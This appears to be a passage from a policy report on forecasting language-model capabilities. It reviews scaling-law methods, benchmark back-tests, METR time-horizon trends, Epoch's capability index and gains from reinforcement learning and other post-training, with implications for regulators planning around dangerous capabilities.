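More recent work still finds problems on which small models outperform large ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 among 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On these 115, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1%, and models with at least 70 billion averaged 41.5%. The gap is partly due to the researchers selecting problems on which small models had done better.

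The effect of scale can also depend on whether models reason before answering. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers 375 comparisons in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one on questions about images when both answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 comparisons, but the result reversed in 101. A forecast based on direct answers may therefore be wrong about whether scale helps or hurts a model that reasons first.

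### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) showed that multiple-choice performance is hard to forecast because it depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with those of the wrong answers. A larger model may assign a higher probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because a particular wrong answer has become even more probable.

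Suppose a small model answers a question with four options. Out of everything it could write next, it gives the right answer a probability of 2%, one wrong option 1%, and the other two 0.5% each. The right answer has half of the total for the four options, and the model chooses it. A larger model gives the right answer 6%, the first wrong option 8%, and the others 1% each. The right answer is now three times as probable, but its share of the total has fallen to 37.5%. The larger model chooses the first wrong option, so the score for the question drops from 1 to 0. This could easily happen when a model learns enough about a subject to give a common misconception a high probability.

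The researchers measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score, where 1 means that more compute always gave a higher score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided this probability by the total probability of all the answer options. Scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

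Continuous scoring did not solve this. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, had removed apparent jumps in the 2023 paper, but it was almost as hard to predict as the probabilities it came from. The second paper, which shares some authors with the first, considerably weakens the hope that a smoother score is enough. It suggests also forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which often rise and fall with the probability of the right one.

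This also points to a weakness in two-step forecasts that use only the loss on correct answers. It is a reason to use safety tests where the model has to produce something that works, although all-or-nothing grading then brings back the problem of long tasks.

### Getting a signal from models that fail

The most direct remedy is to let a weak model try each problem many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports results for four small models given up to 10,000 random attempts at each problem in two difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Most problems received at least one correct answer. With this many attempts, a forecaster can track a success rate as it rises from, say, one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, whereas a test with only a few attempts would probably show zero both times. On tasks with short answers, though, some of these successes will be lucky guesses.

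Repeated attempts soon become expensive. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At the lower price, 3,000 attempts would cost $9 million.

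Snell and colleagues use extra training instead. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that more training examples move it further. They describe the jump as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A sets how fast the score climbs, and E is the loss at which it starts to. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, watched how E changed, and extended the pattern back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast for models with no fine-tuning.

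On four benchmarks, the method predicted, to within 0.1, the loss at which larger models would start to score above chance. It could do this for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute as those used to make the prediction on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two. These ranges are far shorter than the 1,000-fold range of OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, which covered problems that small models could sometimes solve. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute would get about one testing interval of warning at best.

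An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large difference in model size. The researchers used their method to predict when a larger version of Meta's LLaMA 2 would start to solve a hard set of programming problems. They estimated that a model with about 325 billion parameters would have a loss only 0.15 lower than the existing model with 70 billion. Nobody has trained the larger model to check. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

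Giving models hints is currently the method that forecasts furthest ahead. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford make a benchmark gradually easier, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. Small models that score almost nothing without help then score well above zero, and their scores improve smoothly with both more help and more compute. The researchers fit one curve to both effects and use it to forecast how a large model will score without help.

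They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The best hinted forecast, made from models with at most one thousandth of its compute, came within 3 points of that score, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. That forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token. Averaging the forecasts from the two simpler kinds of hint cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several other model families, including on harder benchmarks.

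Without hints, the errors can be very large. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on a maths competition. It scored 12%, and the forecast that used hints was off by 3 points.

The results call for caution, partly because all the target models already existed. The researchers also left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so they didn't check whether the method raises false alarms about abilities that never arrive. The Delphi result depended on training several copies of each small model. With one copy per size, the average error across different forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs worked solutions, which would be sensitive documents if the task were dangerous. The researchers suggest that an agent could start from partway through a successful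 attempt, but they have not tried hints on safety tests.

A different problem is that a finished model may behave well in a thousand tests but badly once in a million real requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful response to each test request. They then examine how the highest values of *p* grow with the number of requests. Measured as −log(−log *p*), these values grow by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in requests.

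Suppose the worst request in 100 has a *p* of 0.001% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm of *p* has fallen by 40%, from 11.5 to 6.9. If it falls by another 40% with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 has a *p* of 1.6% and the worst in 100,000 has 8.3%. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have found nothing, but an attacker using the worst request in 100,000 would need only about a dozen tries.

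The team, mostly from Anthropic, tried this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, not the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers change their approach when one fails. It applies to one model at a time, so it can't predict what a larger model will do. The method would suit a developer about to run thousands of copies of a model on internal work.

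### What a sudden rise would mean for a regulator

If all the small models behind a forecast scored zero, the forecast contains almost no information about when the ability will appear. It may still look reassuring, because extending the flat trend predicts that a larger model will score zero too. A regulator should ask whether the small models beat chance and, if they did not, what other evidence the developer has. The European Commission could ask this of companies that sign its Code of Practice.

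Widely spaced tests have a similar weakness. Suppose a model's failure rate on each step of a ten-step attack halves with each test, from 50% to 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. Its success rate on the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 6%, 26% and 52%. A regulator who saw the first two results and expected equal gains would forecast about 17% for the fourth test, a third of the actual rate. A safety buffer based on those early gains would be much too narrow. An alarm tied to success on single steps could go off at the second test, when the model completes 75% of individual steps but only 6% of whole attacks.

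That works only if the steps improve gradually. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw happened between checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, that interval would last less than a day. If a dangerous capability arrived this abruptly, even daily tests might show nothing one day and the full ability the next, though they would still be far better than a single test on day 40.

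Researchers may eventually be able to predict such a jump by looking inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success on small models, where a known internal change comes before the ability. But it also reports that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that frontier developers have no repeated training runs to use for calibrating a warning.

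Until then, a regulator can't rely on a forecast or a test to leave enough time to build defences. Before the run starts, developers should protect the weights and limit what agents can reach as strictly as they would for a model one risk level above the forecast, at least where the small models gave no usable trend. Developers will sometimes pay for security they turn out not to need. They could reduce that cost with better evidence that the ability is still a long way off, such as step-by-step scores or hinted tests.

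## Forecasting from models that already exist

Outsiders rarely have the small trial models that developers use to forecast, but they can look up or measure the test scores of hundreds of finished models, and they usually know when each came out. They can use these records to predict how a model will do on a difficult test from its scores on ordinary ones, or extend a trend to estimate how well the best models will do next year. For short extrapolations, typical errors are about 6 to 10 percentage points. Forecasts a year or more ahead have more often been too low than too high, because developers keep finding better ways to train models.

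### Many scores, a few factors

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in maths, 30, 50 and 70 in science, and 25, 45 and 65 in coding. You can work out each model's three scores from its average, because maths is always 5 points below the average, science is 5 points above it and coding is equal to it. A fourth model, trained mostly on code, scores 40, 50 and 75. Its average is 55, so the same rule would predict a coding score of 55, which is 20 points too low. A second number, for how good a model is at coding compared with everything else, would correct most of that error.

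*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this idea to 77 pretrained models and eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. The paper used a standard procedure called principal component analysis to find the factors, which are weighted sums of the benchmark scores. The first factor captures as much as possible of the difference between models, and each later factor captures as much as possible of what is left over.

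One factor captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. The first factor is roughly a general ability score, with the most weight on school maths problems (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU). The second is high for models that are better at maths and code than their common-sense scores would suggest, and the third mostly reflects programming.

Within a family, the general factor rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope differs greatly between families. For two families from Meta, the fitted lines are

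Llama 2: general factor = 0.52 × log₁₀(C/10²¹) − 0.92

OPT: general factor = 0.13 × log₁₀(C/10²¹) − 0.41,

where C is compute in FLOP. With 10²³ FLOP, a Llama 2 model would score 0.12 and a model from the older OPT family −0.15. Ten times the compute would raise the OPT model only to −0.02, still below the Llama 2 model. A forecaster who pools all families and looks only at compute will therefore make large errors.

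To predict a new task, the researchers fit an S-curve to the three factors:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c)).

S₁ to S₃ are a model's factors, and fitting the curve sets the weights w₁ to w₃ and the constant c. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones, including on four tasks that earlier research had called emergent. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated by taking the square root of the mean squared errors in the paper.

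| Task | Forecast from factors | Forecast from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps looked like steep but smooth curves. Using ordinary benchmarks and weaker models, the method also predicted how the strongest models, including GPT-4, would score on agent tasks. Its predictions were within about 1.5 points on one collection of tasks and 6 on another. Programming ability had the most weight in both forecasts. The researchers also published their formulas in advance, in May 2024, and by September these had predicted the results of 20 newer models well.

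But this was easier than forecasting a model that does not exist, because the researchers already knew the stronger models' scores on the ordinary benchmarks and used them to calculate the factors. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the method can predict a new family only after someone has tested models from it. For an untrained model, the forecaster must first guess its factors from its planned compute and the slope of its family, and a new training recipe can change that slope.

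The method is still useful for testing checkpoints. An evaluator could run an expensive hacking test on a dozen weaker models, fit the curve, and estimate a new checkpoint's result from its scores on a few cheap benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. However, the estimate would only cover ordinary prompting. They did not extend the method to fine-tuned models or to models that use a lot of computation while answering, as today's frontier models do.

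### Back-tests against compute

A back-test fits a forecasting method on only the older or smaller models and checks its forecasts against the newer or larger ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this for MMLU and the 200-odd tasks of BIG-Bench, using 36 models of 11 designs. Epoch estimated each model's loss from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, then calculated how much compute a model with the ideal balance of the two would have needed to reach that loss. It then fitted an S-curve relating this compute to the benchmark scores.

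When Epoch predicted total scores for models with up to ten times more compute than those in the fit, the average error was 6 points. The error grew as predictions went further beyond the fitted models, and the method did badly when all the models in the fit were weak. Scores on individual tasks were much less predictable. Over half the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

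An average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than a score on a single task, because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. If a forecaster is typically off by 12 points on each of 16 tasks, and the errors are unrelated, the forecast of the average will be off by about 3 points. This is a problem for safety, since a dangerous capability resembles a single task more than an average of 200.

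In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. For each benchmark, they draw a curve that should lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. Their data cover about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and 2,400 more that they tested themselves. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard maths and 42% for graduate-level science.

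To test the curves, the researchers split the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked it on models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But a 2-point miss can mean that twice as many models as intended beat the curve (4% instead of 2%), and the share doesn't measure by how much they beat it. Across all six benchmarks, the curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The researchers tested only within the range of compute they had already seen, so their results are not evidence about larger models.

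Maths was an exception to this pattern. The researchers estimate that the best maths score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best score rose only from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on compute may therefore stay accurate for years on a test of knowledge but fail within months on a skill that developers are working hard to improve.

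### When developers train for the test

Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and many train on similar questions. This distorts forecasts, though it is not cheating and differs from *contamination*, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, for the finding that training on similar questions can make scores look more predictable while mixing in the effect of time.

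In a hypothetical example, older models score 40% with 10²³ FLOP and 50% with 10²⁴. A newer model with 10²⁵ FLOP was trained on questions similar to the test's, and it scores 70%, including 10 points from that training. A straight line fitted to these three scores predicts 83% at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the next model also gains 10 points from such training, it will score 80%. The forecast is too high because it attributes the newer model's gain from this training to compute. On an equally hard test that no model was trained for, the next model would score 70%.

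Training on problems like those in a benchmark also distorts the factors. GSM8K, a test of school maths, has the largest weight in Ruan and colleagues' general factor, so a developer that trains its model heavily on school maths will raise the model's apparent general ability. A forecast of its skill in laboratory biology, for example, would then be too high. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous, and new training on hacking can cause one by making a model better at hacking than its ordinary benchmark scores or its loss would suggest.

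Zhang and colleagues checked whether questions from AIME 2025, a maths competition, had leaked into training data. If they had, models released after the competition should do better on it than their scores on an older maths test would predict. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily have been chance. The check can't rule out a small effect, and it would miss general practice on maths problems that raises scores on both tests. An evaluator that can fine-tune models could give them all the same brief practice before comparing them.

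### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do on SWE-bench Verified, and that forecast can now be scored. The benchmark is a set of 500 real bugs in public software projects that human annotators have checked. To solve one, a model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

Outsiders no longer know how much compute most frontier models use, so Pimpale and colleagues started from release dates. They fitted a straight line from date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. The researchers then used an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score.

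In back-tests on 38 models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points for the best models of their time. Replacing the rating with a general factor like Ruan and colleagues' reduced the error to 8.2 points, but not every frontier model had the necessary scores. Predicting directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. Some of these tests extended only two months ahead, and they used question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks.

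The researchers made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. For weak elicitation, they gave every model the same simple agent program, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. For strong elicitation, they added the best public results, from agent programs that developers had often tailored to the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple agent and 62% with the best one.

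| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation, January 2026 | 85–87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025) |
| Weak elicitation, January 2026 | 54–55% | 77.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, simple agent) |
| Strong elicitation reaches 90% | March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Weak elicitation reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 (Claude Opus 5) |

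The forecasts are ranges because the paper's abstract and main text give slightly different numbers. The 80.9% is Anthropic's own figure, listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. The score with the simple agent comes from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the score for Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the score for Opus 5.

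The forecast for strong elicitation was good. It was 4 to 6 points too high for January, and a model passed 90% within about a month of the predicted date. The forecast for weak elicitation was about 23 points too low, and its date for reaching 90% was at least 16 months too late. The two agents differ, but the later one, mini-SWE-agent, is if anything simpler. The SWE-bench project describes it as a plain loop with a command shell and no other tools.

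The researchers had expected a gap of about 30 points between weak and strong elicitation, but for Opus 4.5 it was about 3. Models had apparently learned to do much of what the elaborate programs used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that new training methods could make their forecasts too low, and according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the paper, some of them already believed this. A tester who relies on a simple agent therefore can't assume that its shortfall will stay the same.

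By then, the benchmark itself had become less useful. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that scores near the top are less informative and that contamination may affect them, and it links to OpenAI's explanation of why the company no longer uses the test. Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 80.9% and 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. On new problems from January 2026, they scored 43.8% and 52.9%, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. The new problems may be harder, so the lower scores don't prove contamination. But the 9-point difference between the two models suggests that the older test had stopped measuring progress.

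Pimpale and colleagues also forecast two other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected scores of 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong elicitation by January 2026, and 90% with strong elicitation around December 2026. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering, they expected a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1.0, the level of human experts, around December 2026. The 95% range for reaching expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning. Scoring these forecasts fairly would require running models from early 2026 with the same agents the paper used. The success of the SWE-bench Verified forecast is not a reason to trust the Cybench forecast, because Cybench is a different test with much less public work on elicitation.

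### Trends in time horizons

Fixed benchmarks stop measuring progress once models solve nearly every task. METR's time horizon has no 100% ceiling because it measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the model's chance of success is 50%. A model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour, and on the same curve it would complete about 15% of four-hour tasks.

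*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, March 2025) estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. According to METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024.

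METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 50 minutes, came out 634 days before the update. The table extends that horizon to the date of the update at each of these rates.

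| Doubling time | Horizon predicted for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (average since 2019) | 7 hours |
| 185 days (2024, Greenblatt) | 9 hours |
| 135 days (2025, Greenblatt) | 22 hours |
| 4 months (2024, METR's faster estimate) | 31 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026, METR) | 46 hours |

The long-run average gave a forecast about four times too low, while the faster rate that METR had mentioned as a possibility came close. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. But in March 2025 nobody could be sure which rate to use, because few frontier models had come out in the previous year and the two estimates for 2024 differ by half. Restarting the forecast from each new model also helps. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of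 the year, which was still too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Part of the mismatch may come from a change of tasks. METR noted in February 2026 that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the set had become too easy for the best models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had already revised the set in January, re-estimated 14 models, and found that most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The November update added much longer tasks. The 27-hour and 50-minute estimates therefore come from different sets, which makes comparing them rougher than comparing estimates from a single set.

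The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If people need twice as long for every task as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the doubling time stays the same. However, an error mainly in the times for the hardest tasks would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

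METR's trend covers tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can do half of all jobs that take people 27 hours. The same update included work that needs judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

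*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison does not directly test METR's trend, because the extrapolations start from a general capability index rather than from METR's measurements, but it is still a good reason not to use that trend to forecast the automation of ordinary work. The trend is probably a better guide to hacking, because an attack either works or fails and a model can practise attacks in the same way as it can practise the tasks METR measures.

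### Epoch's capability index

Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, much like Ruan and colleagues' general factor. Older models have results on older benchmarks and newer models on harder ones, and enough models have been tested on both for Epoch to link the two sets of benchmarks. Epoch can therefore keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks become too easy for new models.

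Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 models that set a record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. Extended to 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, it gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Epoch reported in its November newsletter that Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is at the top of the range and about 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

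One model in ten should fall outside a range of this kind, so a single score at the edge is weak evidence that progress has sped up again. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also scored above the line in September, with 169 compared to the line's value of about 165, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 in November. A government that plans with the old line should at least shift it upwards.

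The index has broken from its trend before. Until early 2025, models that did not reason at length before answering improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, they would have reached about 146 in November 2026. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason, reached 147 in April 2025, 19 months earlier. Forecasters could not have relied on the 90% range around the old trend to allow for this jump, because the range covers scatter around a steady trend but not a new way of training.

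In its April 2026 report on this acceleration, Epoch cautions that the evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these skills, partly because a computer can check the answers. Other abilities may not have sped up as much, so the index's rate may overstate how quickly models are gaining skills relevant to biological weapons.

### The frontier and one planned model

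These methods are most useful for planning around when at least one developer will probably reach a given level. A health ministry that needs a year to replace old hospital software can use them to estimate when public models are likely to pass a hacking test that today's models almost pass. The estimate should be a range. Epoch's 90% range for November is almost 10 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. The past breaks suggest leaving more room for an early arrival than for a late one.

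The dates refer to release, but developers can use a model internally before then, as happened for at least six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone planning against theft or misuse by staff should therefore assume earlier dates.

A trend is much less informative about a particular planned model. The model may be small, specialised or unusually good, and a line fitted to record-setting models describes only the best models of their time. The EU's advance notice of large runs helps only a little, because compute alone is a poor guide to capability. In the lines fitted to Llama 2 and OPT, a tenfold increase in compute raised the general factor four times as much in one family as in the other, although Meta developed both.

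Officials could get a better estimate by asking the developer how its last few models scored relative to their training compute, and whether it has changed its training recipe or begun training on tasks close to the dangerous capability. Once a checkpoint exists, its scores on ordinary benchmarks are more useful than these answers, because they can replace the guessed factors in a forecast like Ruan and colleagues'. A developer could send those scores at each of its trigger points without giving anyone access to the model. Even an unusually low forecast would not justify skipping the hacking test, because the developer may have trained the model for hacking.

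## Capability added after pretraining

Cursor, which makes programming software, built its coding models Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model. It did 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining. Composer 1.5 did better on the company's own benchmark, especially on hard tasks. A forecast based only on pretraining would have predicted the same score for both models.

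Models can gain ability from longer reasoning, tools such as a web browser, and better agent software, as well as from reinforcement learning. Customers or criminals can supply the first three after release, without the developer's help.

How much a pretraining forecast underestimates a model's capability after post-training depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar pretraining compute. The base models were already close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on hard maths and on following instructions. Hacking is probably more like maths.

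### One scale for different gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for these improvements, the *compute-equivalent gain*. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model that receives the improvement, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.

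One example is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning it to use tools therefore improved its scores on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Computation per use |
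|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software for programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 maths solutions | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much extra training compute would match the improvement from each of several techniques applied after pretraining. Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The paper reports no new experiments and presents each estimate with low confidence. Many of these techniques are now ordinary practice, so the estimates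 are mainly of historical interest.

The unit is also easy to misread, because a huge gain may just mean that pretraining is a poor way to improve at the task. Suppose a technique adds 7 points to a benchmark score. If ten times the pretraining compute would have added 10 points, the gain is 10^0.7, or about 5. If ten times the compute would have added only 3.5 points, the gain is 10^2, or 100. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions, for example, had a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Forecasters also can't safely multiply the gains of several techniques, because nobody knows how much they overlap.

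A newer estimate, from August 2025, covers reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and found a gain of about 9x on graduate-level science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x. The extra training probably took less than 20% more compute. For Claude, the training and the longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly 3. Epoch had to guess which base model was used for each reasoning model, and about 10% of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

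*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of general ability halves about every two months. The estimate includes gains from better pretraining as well as from everything added afterwards, and it depends partly on weights that the author chose by judgement.

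### Forecasting reinforcement learning

If developers could forecast the gains from reinforcement learning as they forecast loss, much of this problem would go away. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large attempt. The team, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They fitted this curve to the early part of a run:

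R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise too fast to fit the curve.

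In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and let the run continue to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A larger model also followed its curve when they extended its training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of the recipe suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

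The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same stretch of the main run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 74%.

This is a good result, but doubling the length of a run is a fairly easy test. Take a hypothetical run with R₀ = 25%, A = 65%, C_mid = 5,000 and B = 1. It scores 61.4% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 63.1% at 100,000, so a forecast of no change would be off by less than 2 points. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated over a gap in compute of at least 10,000-fold.

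The ceiling also depends as much on the training recipe as on the model. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of their baseline, its ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Anyone relying on the earlier curve would have mistaken a rounding problem for the limit of the model's ability. Some recipes are too unstable to follow a curve. The team's baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes unstable runs for which the researchers used the best score so far instead of a curve.

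Work from 2026 disputes how much a fitted ceiling means. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably unless the run is long enough to level off. They used a straight line for the earlier part of the run instead:

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the model's pretraining loss, and f(L) is its score after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning beyond C_ref adds g points to the score. This relationship was fitted to small models that learned chess from records of human games and then practised on puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted the later scores well, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter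 language model trained on maths showed the same pattern.

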